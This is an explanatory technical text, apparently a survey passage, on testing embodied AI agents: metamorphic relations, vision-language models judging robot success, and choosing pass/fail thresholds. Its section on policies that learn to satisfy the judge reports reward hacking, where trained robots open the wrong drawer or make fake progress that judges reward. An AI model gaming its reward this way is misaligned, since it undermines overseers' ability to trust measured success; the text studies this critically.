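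$$\text{route}(M(\text{room}), M(\text{instruction})) = M(\text{route}(\text{room}, \text{instruction})).$$

If the agent stops 2 m to the right of the entrance and 5 m into the room on the first run, it should stop 2 m to the left and 5 m in on the second. The expected output for the second run comes from the first, and the tester can measure the deviation with nDTW or any other distance between routes.

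But a mirrored room isn't equivalent in every respect. Its signs read backwards, so an agent that relies on them may have good reason to behave differently. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), which mirrors scenes to create training data, also points out that the robot's base stays where it was, so the arm has to reach the mirrored points in a different configuration. A relation that required mirrored joint angles would fail a robot that works correctly. It is safer to compare gripper positions, or only whether the robot completed both tasks.

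*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) compares drones' outbound and return flights. When two drones fly separate routes without obstacles and then fly back, each should cover about the same distance in about the same time both ways. When a single drone passes an obstacle, the test requires at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction, but not equal numbers, because the obstacle may have an irregular shape. This rule is sensible, but it is not really a relation between the two flights, because each can be checked without the other.

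### Contradictions in what an agent reports

An agent can complete a task despite misjudging its surroundings. *MetaSpace*, a framework for testing agents built on multimodal language models, describes three ways this happens. The agent may misjudge a distance and take three steps instead of two, which has no consequences in a simulator without physical collisions. It may misjudge a direction and correct itself by trial and error. Or it may succeed by luck, as when a 1.7 m tall agent judges a 2 m door to be 1.8 m high and walks through it. The paper calls these "false positive" successes. They involve capability errors, but the passes are correct because the agent completed the task, unlike the false passes that audits have found in manipulation benchmarks.

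To find such errors, MetaSpace takes images from recorded runs and asks the agent, for example, which way it moved between two of them or how far apart two objects are. The answers have to satisfy six relations:

| Relation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | The directions from A to B and from B to C determine the direction from A to C | The lamp is east of the sofa and the sofa east of the door, but the lamp is west of the door |
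| Symmetry | From B to A, the direction is reversed and the distance is the same | Table to bed is 3 steps, bed to table is 4 |
| Contradiction | Two different answers to one question can't both be right | The agent accepts both "2 steps" and "3 steps" |
| Triangle inequality | Going directly is never longer than going via a third point | A to B and B to C are 2 steps each, but A to C is 6 |
| Size with depth | An object that looks half as tall is twice as far away | A chair shrinks from 100 to 50 pixels, but its estimated distance grows only from 2 to 3 m |
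| Size ratio | The ratio of two objects' real sizes is the same in every image | The door is twice as tall as the chair in one image and three times as tall in another |

The agent has to answer in a fixed format, which lets MetaSpace turn each answer into a fact in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction. The violation of transitivity in the table would consist of three facts:

1. `eastOf(lamp, sofa)`
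2. `eastOf(sofa, door)`
3. `westOf(lamp, door)`

The relation becomes the Prolog rule `eastOf(X, Z) :- eastOf(X, Y), eastOf(Y, Z)`, which means X is east of Z if X is east of Y and Y is east of Z. With the lamp as X, the sofa as Y and the door as Z, the first two facts satisfy the conditions, so Prolog derives `eastOf(lamp, door)`. The agent's third answer contradicts this, and MetaSpace records a violation.

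The violation does not show which answers are wrong. If the objects stand in the order door, sofa, lamp from west to east, only the third answer is wrong. If they stand in the opposite order, the third answer is right and the other two are wrong. An agent that confused east and west every time would get all three answers wrong and still pass, because the reversed directions are also consistent with each other.

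### How agents and people scored

*MetaSpace* tested agents based on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and DeepSeek-VL2-small, using images from 158 runs of a household robot, a robot arm and a drone. Each agent received the same 30,300 test cases. Together they produced 90,422 errors, which means about half of all checks found a violation. An agent's score for a spatial ability is the share of test cases without a violation. Averaged over eight abilities, the agents scored between 0.44 and 0.52, while five people who answered a tenth of the questions scored 0.96. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores may not apply to current models.

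The comparison slightly favours people because the two relations about size need a tolerance, which the developers set so that about 90% of people's estimates would fall within it. This can't explain most of the gap, because the other four relations have no tolerance. On the size-with-depth relation, relaxing the tolerance by half raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.44 to 0.48, and people still scored 0.97.

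The agents scored below 0.38 on every ability that involves directions, but mostly above 0.5 on those that involve distances and sizes. The paper attributes this to the models' training, which contains more about the properties of objects than about directions in space. Part of the difference may also arise because some relations are easier to satisfy by chance. Guessing among eight compass directions would satisfy the symmetry relation one time in eight, while three distances picked at random between 0 and 1 would satisfy the basic triangle inequality, as stated in the table, five times in six. The scores for different abilities are therefore hard to compare without knowing what guessing would score on each.

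Unstable answers could also cause violations. The developers ran 720 test cases five times each with GPT-4o and found no significant difference between the runs. But their statistical test detects only systematic differences between runs, so a model that answered at random in every run would usually pass it.

### How accurate the relations are

The developers checked 1,000 of the reported errors by hand and found nine false alarms, a precision of 99.1%. All nine involved the two relations with a tolerance, but some of the other relations aren't strictly true either. Under the paper's transitivity rule, east followed by north must give northeast. But ten steps east and one step north lead to a point less than 6° from due east, and an agent that called this "east" would be right. Perhaps the check found no false alarms of this kind because such cases were rare in the data, or because the checkers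 accepted the same rule.

The size-ratio relation can report a violation when two sets of estimates are almost identical, because the printed formula compares the difference between two ratios with 0.05. Suppose an agent estimates a door at 2 m in both images, and a cup at 10 cm in one and 10.1 cm in the other. The ratio of door to cup falls from 20 to 19.8, which counts as a violation. Dividing the cup's size by the door's would give a pass. The text describes the tolerance as a relative error, which would solve the problem if the program calculates it that way.

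*MetaSpace* estimates how many errors its relations miss by pooling the errors that it and five benchmarks found in the same runs. Five reviewers judged 1,080 of these errors to matter for the task. MetaSpace had found 988 of them, and the 92 it missed (8.5%) were answers that were consistent with each other but wrong. The true share of missed errors could be much higher, because the pool contains only errors that at least one method found, and no other method found more than 38% of them. The pool leaves out any consistent mistake that none of the benchmarks covered.

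The agent at the door underestimates the door's height by 10%. If it also underestimates the height of a 1 m chair by 10%, its estimate for the door is still twice its estimate for the chair, so the size-ratio relation holds and the check misses the error. Only a comparison with the door's true height, which the simulator stores, would reveal it.

The same limit affects the paper's proposed remedy. Asking GPT-4o to place the objects on an 11-by-11 grid before answering raised its score on one kind of directional question from 0.11 to 0.45, whereas asking it to reason step by step raised the score only to 0.15. But answers read from a single grid are largely consistent even if the model put the objects in the wrong places. Comparing the grids with the simulator's map would show how much of the improvement came from more accurate answers.

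### Proving that a policy did worse than it could have

Relations can also test what an agent does. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action for every state. A bad outcome doesn't always mean that the policy is faulty, because a self-driving car may face a crash that no driver could avoid. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, find avoidable failures by comparing a state with an easier one. In their highway game, the easier state has less traffic. If the policy gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was avoidable, since the same driving decisions would have worked there.

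The argument is valid in the game, but it could fail on a real road. Removing a slow lorry might let the car behind it speed up and close the gap the policy had used. The lighter traffic would then not be easier, and the crash would not prove a fault in the policy.

In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a calculation for planning problems in which every action has a known effect and cost. Let $c_\pi(t)$ be the cost of the policy's plan from state $t$, or infinity if the policy never reaches the goal, and let $h^*(t)$ be the cost of the best possible plan from $t$. They call $t$ a bug if $c_\pi(t) > h^*(t)$. Checking this directly is as hard as finding the best plan, so it would be too slow for a quick test.

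Instead, they use a number $D(s,t)$ that says how much easier $t$ is than another state $s$, at the least:

$$D(s,t) \le h^*(s) - h^*(t).$$

Suppose a delivery robot's task is at least 2 steps shorter from $t$ than from $s$, and the policy takes 10 steps from $s$ and 9 from $t$. Since 10 steps are enough from $s$, 8 must be enough from $t$, so the policy wasted at least one step. In general, $t$ is a bug whenever $c_\pi(s) - D(s,t) < c_\pi(t)$, because

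$$h^*(t) \;\le\; h^*(s) - D(s,t) \;\le\; c_\pi(s) - D(s,t) \;<\; c_\pi(t).$$

The tester does not need to find the best plan from either state. The method also works when $t$ is the harder state. If a closed door makes the best plan from $t$ at most 2 steps longer than the best plan from $s$, then $D(s,t) = -2$, and a policy that takes 10 steps from $s$ and 13 from $t$ has wasted at least one step from $t$.

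This result shows that the run from $t$ is the faulty one, whereas a contradiction in MetaSpace doesn't show which run is at fault. But the test can't detect a policy that wastes the same number of steps from every starting point. If the best plans take 10 and 8 steps and the policy takes 14 and 12, the difference is still the expected 2, so the test finds no fault.

A program calculates $D$ from a formal model of the task. It splits the variables that describe a state into groups, finds a bound for each group and adds the bounds. Eisenhut and colleagues used $D$ to build two kinds of oracle. One changes a single variable of the state under test, such as the position of a parcel, and runs the policy from up to ten of the resulting states. The other stores the lowest known cost for every state encountered so far and uses $D$ to pass improvements on to related states. One low-cost run can therefore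 expose bugs in states tested much earlier.

They tested neural-network policies on nine families of planning problems. In six of them, every oracle was fast enough for a full comparison. The table shows the share of test states that each oracle proved to be bugs:

| | Changed states | Shared costs | Search for a better plan | Shared costs and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
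| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| MBlocks | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| Floortile | 1.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Eisenhut and colleagues emphasise that relations find bugs faster. In Transport and two other families, a search-based oracle took more than half an hour to overtake the shared-cost oracle combined with a short search. Given enough time, however, searching for a better plan found more bugs than relations alone in all six families above, and adding relations to the search helped noticeably only in Satellite. The guarantee also depends on a complete model of what every action does, which exists for a planning puzzle but not for a kitchen.

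### When a harder task takes fewer steps

In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar argument without such a model. In one example, an agent in a simulated home took 367 steps to find the toilet. When they gave it an intermediate goal to reach first, it took only 113 steps in total. Adding a stop can't make the shortest route shorter, so the 367-step route was not the shortest.

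One study tested four navigation models with four changes: a temporary different target, one replaced action, a narrower camera view, and different lighting or materials. None of these changes should shorten the agent's route, but on average the route was shorter in 31.9% of tests. Chance could explain this, as it could CanTest's successful reruns. However, randomly altering the models' weights shortened the route in only 2–3% of tests, which suggests that chance accounts for few of the shorter routes. This control is imperfect because altering the weights may also make an agent worse.

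Each violation proves that a shorter route exists, because the agent has walked it. It does not prove that the agent made a bad decision on the longer route. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the agent saw more of the home on its way to the temporary target, which allowed it to skip a room later. The original run was longer because the agent knew less, and searching the wrong room first may have been reasonable. In another example, the agent took 149 steps to find a bed in bright light and 44 in dim light. It entered the right room early in the longer run but failed to recognise the bed, which is an error of perception rather than planning.

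### Comparing the movements of vision-language-action models

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tests five vision-language-action models on two simulated robot arms. It uses five relations to compare the gripper's path before and after a change to the test. Three require the path to stay about the same when the change replaces the instruction's verb with a synonym, adds an object away from the target, or alters the light slightly. The other two require the path to change, one when the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple" and the other when the apple is moved. If the target moves by $\Delta p$, the distance between the two paths must lie between $\alpha\lVert\Delta p\rVert$ and $\beta\lVert\Delta p\rVert$, which allows for the arm's geometry.

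Testers need both relations that require the robot's path to stay the same and relations that require it to change. A robot that ignored its cameras and repeated one memorised movement would satisfy the first three relations and fail only when the path had to change. A changed path is still weak evidence that the robot understood the instruction. A robot told not to pick up the apple could knock it off the table and still satisfy the negation relation, if its path differed enough from the one it took when told to pick the apple up.

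Valle and colleagues measure the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If two people each walked along one of the paths without turning back, adjusting their speeds to stay close together, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest rope that could connect them all the way. It depends on the largest gap, whereas dynamic time warping adds up all the gaps.

They started from 1,864 runs that the benchmark's checker had passed and applied all five changes to each, which gave 9,320 new runs. The checker failed 4,295 of these. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the new runs violated a relation at three tolerances:

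| Tolerance | All runs | Runs the checker failed | Runs the checker passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.2 m | 48% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.3 m | 25% | 33% | 18% |

The overall rates are of little use for judging the models, because Valle and colleagues used a preliminary analysis to set the tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances. About 80%, 50% and 20% of the distances would exceed them whichever models were tested. The last two columns are more informative. They show that violations were only slightly more common in runs that the checker marked as failures, so the relations measure something other than task success.

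Valle and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two oracles complement each other. Two experts watched videos of 192 sampled failures, half from each kind of oracle. Among the violations they found collisions, unsteady movements and needlessly long paths that the checker had not flagged. But they were asked to explain why the robot had failed, not to judge whether it had, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. Valle and colleagues call violations only potential faults. A robot that reaches around a cup on the left in one run and on the right in the next can act correctly both times and still exceed any of the three tolerances.

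The checker's verdicts are uncertain for the negated instructions, which make up a fifth of the new runs. The paper doesn't report whether the checker's rule was reversed for these runs. If it wasn't, a checker that tests whether the robot picked up the apple would fail every robot that correctly left it alone.

Repeating some of the original tests unchanged would make the violations easier to interpret. If two runs of the same test typically differ by 0.15 m, a tolerance of 0.1 m mostly detects the robot's ordinary variation, but a difference of 0.3 m after changing one word is more likely to be due to the change. The repeats would also show how many of the 4,295 failures were due to the changes.

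## Vision-language models as judges of success

A success checker for the fridge task reads the bottle's position from the simulator. In a real kitchen there is no simulator to read from, so testers usually have a person watch the robot. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoEval* that evaluating one robot model, OpenVLA, took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour. Many researchers therefore show a recording of the rollout to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, and ask it whether the robot succeeded.

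### From video to verdict

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a typical judge. It receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. The prompt asks whether the robot had completed the instruction by the end of the attempt. The model then gives a score to each of two possible answers, $z_1$ for "true" and $z_0$ for "false". Apart from two negligible corrections, the probability of success is

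$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}}.$$

Chen fitted the constant $T$, here 0.9, on labelled recordings to calibrate the probabilities. If "true" scores 1.8 higher than "false", $p$ is 0.88, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so the rollout passes. Other judges return a grade from 1 to 5, an estimate of progress for every frame, or a written explanation.

The expected output $y^{*}$ never appears in this procedure. The prior knowledge $K$ is whatever the model has learned about drawers and bottles, and nobody can look up how far a drawer must move for the model to classify it as open. In AutoEval's human-run tests, a drawer counted as open at 1.5 cm. The automatic judge receives only the question "is the drawer open?" and has to infer the threshold from labelled pictures. The tester doesn't have to write predicates, and the judge can accept a bottle on any shelf without a list of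 shelves. But if the judge's standard is wrong, the tester can't fix it by editing a line of code.

The judge also misses anything that happens between frames, which are almost seven seconds apart in a one-minute video. Sampled signals in temporal logic have the same limitation.

### The first judges

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) turned success detection into question answering in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They trained Flamingo, an early vision-language model, on short clips paired with questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert the small gear?" and answers from human labels. For the gear tasks, a rollout passed only if the first clip showed the task undone and the last showed it done.

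"Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors" compared Flamingo with detectors that other teams had built for each setting. On the gear tasks, the custom detectors scored 97–99% and Flamingo 82–96%, although that test set included the training recordings. With a camera on the other side of the basket, the custom detectors fell to 51–86% and Flamingo only to 76–91%. Flamingo had more difficulty with new instructions, scoring 59% on simulated household tasks that were not in its training data, when guessing would score 50%. Its general knowledge evidently helped more with an unfamiliar view than with an unfamiliar task.

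Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a model to detect and explain failures. Recordings of failures are scarce, so they altered successful demonstrations in a simulator to fail in seven ways, such as leaving the gripper open, letting the object slip, turning the gripper to the wrong angle or taking the wrong object. Each change supplied both the label and the explanation. This produced 49,000 examples from 79 tasks. A model trained this way may learn to recognise how the failures were made, and real failures may look different.

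### AutoEval

AutoEval runs tests on a real robot arm day and night. After each rollout, a classifier uses the last camera image to judge whether the task succeeded, and a second robot policy resets the objects for the next attempt. If the reset fails repeatedly, the system messages a person. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each scene on about 1,000 labelled images, and used it only if it was right more than 95% of the time. One 24-hour run of about 850 rollouts needed three human interventions.

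AutoEval's success rates for six policies on five tasks had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run evaluation, where 1 is perfect. Evaluation in a simulated copy of the scenes was less reliable. One policy put an eggplant in a sink in 47 of 50 real rollouts but in only 6 of 50 simulated ones.

A correlation between success rates can hide errors in the verdicts. If the classifier wrongly passed five rollouts for every policy, the correlation would still be perfect. AutoEval made a smaller error in the same direction, reporting 408 successes over 1,500 rollouts where the human evaluation reported 379. AutoEval's count was higher for 10 of the 30 combinations of policy and task, lower for 2 and equal for 18. The largest difference was in folding a cloth, where AutoEval credited one policy with 12 successes instead of 3, moving it from fourth place to second.

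It is unclear whether people judged the same rollouts as the classifier. Zhou and colleagues describe 50 rollouts for each method of evaluation, which suggests separate sets. But eight of the matching pairs are counts between 1 and 49, such as 38 and 38, and that many exact matches would be very unlikely if the sets were separate. Even if the rollouts were the same, a false pass and a false failure could cancel out and leave the counts equal.

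Three of the 50 eggplant-task rollouts examined more closely were false passes, which the paper links to failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous attempt, a classifier that uses only the last image will count the new attempt as a success. Du and colleagues' rule for the gears, which also checks the first clip, would catch this error.

### FailBench

AutoEval's classifiers only had to judge scenes they had been trained on. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well judges work on recordings from many laboratories. It contains 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. The tasks include household chores, picking items from bins and assembling parts. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. For the rest, someone either made the mistake on purpose or altered a recording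 of a success. The labels come from the original sources, but Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any that had a wrong or ambiguous label.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes passed}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures failed}}{\text{all failures}}\right).$$

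A judge that gives every rollout the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however many of the rollouts failed. Its ordinary accuracy can be high if most rollouts match that verdict. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the rollouts were failures. On 60 recordings from the same source, half of them successes, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

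The table shows each model's average over 13 sources and its score on the hardest one, a set of teleoperated assembly tasks. The average excludes the fourteenth source because that source contains only failures.

| Model | Group | Average | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.54 |
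| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | general | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 |

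Training models to detect failures did not improve their performance outside the training data. Navasardyan and colleagues also tested the general model from which each of the five detectors was made. RoboReward-8B, ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC-7B scored 4 to 9 points lower than their original models, and the other two scored about the same as theirs. Guardian scored much higher than its original model on two sources from its own developers (0.85 compared with 0.56 on one of them), but lower on the other eleven (0.60 compared with 0.64).

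The evidence on robotics training in general is more limited, with only two such models and no comparison with their originals. HY-Embodied-0.5 has about 2 billion parameters and scored about the same as the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its low score may be due to its size.

A balanced accuracy of 0.77 means roughly one wrong verdict in four when successes and failures are equally common, but it doesn't show whether the judge more often accepts failures or rejects successes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of its rollouts. A judge that accepts 94% of successes and rejects 60% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and would report a success rate of 51%. A judge that accepts 60% of successes and rejects 94% of failures has the same balanced accuracy but would report a success rate of 17%.

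### Failures that the judges missed

The judges did best when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and worst when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly. Navasardyan and colleagues inferred the broader pattern from an informal inspection of errors, mostly Gemma-4-31B's, and claim no statistical support for it.

Gemma's written reasoning shows how some false passes happened. In one rollout, the gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. The grapes seemed to be between its fingers in one camera view, but the other two views showed them still on the table. Gemma had all three views and passed the rollout. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as visible in the bowl. Gemma also tended to pass rollouts despite unresolved doubts in its reasoning. For example,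 when a toy was at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside but no answer.

Navasardyan and colleagues describe a systematic bias towards success, but they showed it only for Gemma. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B have the opposite bias and judge almost everything a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues also conclude that more reasoning does not correct the bias, because Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones (1,868 characters against 1,464). Harder cases probably cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, so this comparison can't show how more reasoning would affect the answer in a given case.

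Cropping the image improved the judge's results slightly. A model first marked the part of the image needed to judge the outcome, and the judge then saw only that part. Gemini's average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models gained about as much, at three times the cost.

Newer models do very well on some recordings. Chen tested several on a low-cost arm, the SO-101, and on recordings from other robots and laboratories that were not in RoboJev's robot training data:

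| Balanced accuracy | SO-101 | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model RoboJev was made from | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev's extra training, which included other SO-101 recordings, helped on that arm but not elsewhere, as in FailBench. The general models received four frames instead of ten, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Their scores also fell by 14 to 18 points even though they lacked RoboJev's training, so the recordings from other laboratories are probably harder as well as less familiar to RoboJev. A tester should therefore measure a judge on labelled rollouts from the robot and tasks it will be used for.

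### How often anyone checks the judge

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, which they call verifiers, and sort them by the source of the judgement: people, written rules, trained models, or the robot's own model through signals such as its uncertainty. They argue that judgements reveal less about the task when they take less time and fewer resources to obtain. For example, a robot's own confidence takes almost no resources to obtain, but it describes the robot rather than the result. Human judgement comes closest to what the instruction meant, but it takes many resources to collect.

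Wan and colleagues find that benchmark papers report success rates far more often than the error rate of the check that produces them. When researchers do compare a judge with human labels, they seldom report how reliable those labels are. Wan and colleagues don't count how many of the 150 works in their survey omit these figures, but the survey includes an audit of 13 resources for evaluating robots or judges. For 11 of them, someone had measured the judge's error on the kind of data it was used for.

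The other two, WorldEval and WorldGym, use a vision-language model to judge generated videos of what a robot would do. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, WorldGym's judge, GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on real recordings from one source, but that figure may not hold for generated video. In another system, GE-Sim 2.0, the judge's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded and generated rollouts. Scores can also vary a lot by source, as GPT-4o's average of 0.69 on FailBench shows.

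Wan and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a judge report nine metrics, including separate rates of false passes and false failures, the agreement between two human annotators, and the judge's error on a robot it was not trained on.

### Policies that learn to satisfy the judge

Researchers also use judges' verdicts as rewards to train robots. An occasional false pass does more damage here than in evaluation, because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. If a judge passes a robot that only holds its gripper near the drawer handle, the robot can learn to do that instead of completing the task.

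Wan and colleagues, whose search ended in July 2026, describe this as well studied for language models but largely undeveloped in robotics. There were already examples in robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot was trained to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's rewards. The rewards rose, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the only reward, training failed mainly in this way. The judges can make very basic mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 when the robot failed to open a drawer and 2 out of 5 when it opened one.

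Checking the true success rate makes those failures easy to notice, but *CriticHack* (2026) found one that such a check would miss. After a policy was trained to open a drawer with rewards from Robometer, a learned judge, it succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often than before, but it also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training with the simulator's own success signal raised the success rate without raising the wrong-drawer rate. The same effect appeared with a second judge, RoboReward-8B, and on a physical robot.

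Most of the policy's early failures made little progress, and the judge gave them low scores. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so training replaced some of the low-scoring failures with successes and others with wrong-drawer openings. This could happen even if the judge scored opening the right drawer higher still. Before training, researchers can check whether any kind of failure scores much higher than the rest.

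Wan and colleagues propose that a panel of other judges also score the policy before and after training. If the training judge's score rises by $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and the panel's by $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$, the ratio $\Delta_{\text{panel}}/\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ estimates what fraction of the gain is real. This works only if the panel doesn't share the training judge's mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so either might have confirmed a false gain from training on the other. A sample of human verdicts, sorted by type of failure, would be a safer check.

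### People disagree too

People sometimes disagree about whether an agent succeeded, so no judge can match every human label. In Du and colleagues' simulated house, this disagreement meant that a person's balanced accuracy was only about 88%. Flamingo's was close to that on familiar tasks, at 83–85%.

People agree much more on whether a robot succeeded when success has a clear definition. In *PACER* (2026), a study of robots taking computers apart, two raters using fixed criteria agreed on success in all 100 cases. In *PROVE* (2026), which evaluates robots that move around and handle objects, a second annotator matched the first on 95.4% of 1,000 rollouts. The paper's automatic judge matched the benchmark's human labels 96.8% of the time, so on clear tasks in a familiar benchmark, an automatic judge can agree with a person about as often as another person does.

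Annotators in *RoboGaze* (2026) agreed less about whether a generated robot video contained a failure when the video was long. Their agreement was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those over 80 seconds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grading quality can be at least as consistent as judging failure. Engineers who used written descriptions of each grade to rate 908 successful runs for Valle and colleagues reached 0.85 on the same kind of scale.

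People can easily tell whether a drawer is open, so disagreement among them doesn't explain why a judge would call a closed drawer open. It might explain part of the low scores on assembly, where the video may not show whether a part is properly seated. Several of FailBench's sources also recorded forces or sound, which the judges did not receive. FailBench has no human score on the same frames, so nobody knows how far above 0.77 a person could score.

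The published scores also leave out many of the cases on which people would disagree. FailBench excludes several sources' intermediate categories, such as partial progress. Chen collected 200 clips from public robot datasets, but in 65 of them the person labelling the clips could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev's accuracy of 93.3% covers only the other 135. A judge that has to answer "true" or "false" will still give a verdict on the 65 unclear clips, and a tester who doesn't watch the videos can't tell those verdicts from the rest.

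## Turning measurements into a pass or a fail

Most of the oracles described so far produce a number, such as a distance, a robustness value or a judge's estimate of the probability of success. To turn that number into a verdict, a tester has to choose a threshold, combine the values from different moments of a rollout, and decide how many times to run the test. Each of these choices can change the verdict even when the measurements are accurate.

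### Choosing a threshold

The easiest option is to copy a threshold from earlier work. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a competition in which a flight counted as dangerous if the drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, trace this figure to an earlier study that based it on the size of its drone. They labelled the safety of their own flights by hand because they wanted a more precise assessment than a fixed limit allows. A shared limit makes results comparable, but a larger drone would need a different limit.

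A tester can also choose the threshold from labelled runs. Suppose people watch 40 runs in which a robot had to stop beside a sofa, and decide that it did so in 20 of them. The tester then tries four limits on the distance between the robot and the sofa:

| Limit | Successes failed (of 20) | Failures passed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 9 | 0 |
| 1 m | 4 | 1 |
| 2 m | 1 | 5 |
| 3 m | 0 | 11 |

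A limit of 1 m gives the fewest wrong verdicts. If a false pass is ten times as bad as a false failure, 0.5 m is better. If nine out of ten runs succeed in normal use, 3 m gives the fewest wrong verdicts, although it passes more than half of the failures. The tester therefore needs to know how bad each error is and how often the robot fails. The tester should also check the chosen limit on new runs.

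### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful runs alone and guarantees a limit on false failures. The tester records $n$ successful runs, takes the highest deviation in each, and sorts these values. For a permitted false-failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\theta$ is the $k$-th smallest value, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad P(s_{\text{new}} > \theta) \le \alpha$$

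for the highest deviation $s_{\text{new}}$ of a new successful run. The reason is that the new value is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. With 20 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 20, so $\theta$ is the highest of the 20 values. The new run exceeds it only if it has the highest value of all 21, which has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. For $\alpha = 0.01$ the tester needs at least 99 runs.

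This argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ values is equally likely. The assumption fails if the tester records the 20 runs in a bright kitchen and then tests in a dim one, or records them before a software update and tests after it. It also fails when a search keeps changing the scene to provoke failures, which is a problem because testers deliberately look for unusual conditions.

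Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over the sets of 20 runs that the tester might have recorded. For 12% of these sets ($0.9^{20}$), the threshold fails more than a tenth of successful runs. The guarantee also doesn't limit false passes.

Seligmann and colleagues use a conformal method to set both of VLA-FAIL's thresholds. They keep each threshold constant throughout a run because separate thresholds for each time step do not suit tasks whose runs vary greatly in length, such as their drawer task. If each signal had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate could reach 10%. They state that VLA-FAIL gives no formal safety guarantee.

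### Combining the values from one rollout

Suppose a drone has to stay at least 1.5 m from obstacles, and its log contains the distance to the nearest one every second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 4.0 | 2.8 | **1.4** | 2.1 | 1.9 | **1.3** | **1.2** | **1.4** | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | Verdict |
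|---|---|
| Worst moment: fail if the smallest distance is below 1.5 m | Fail, at 1.2 m |
| First crossing: stop and fail at the first value below 1.5 m | Fail after 2 s, at 1.4 m |
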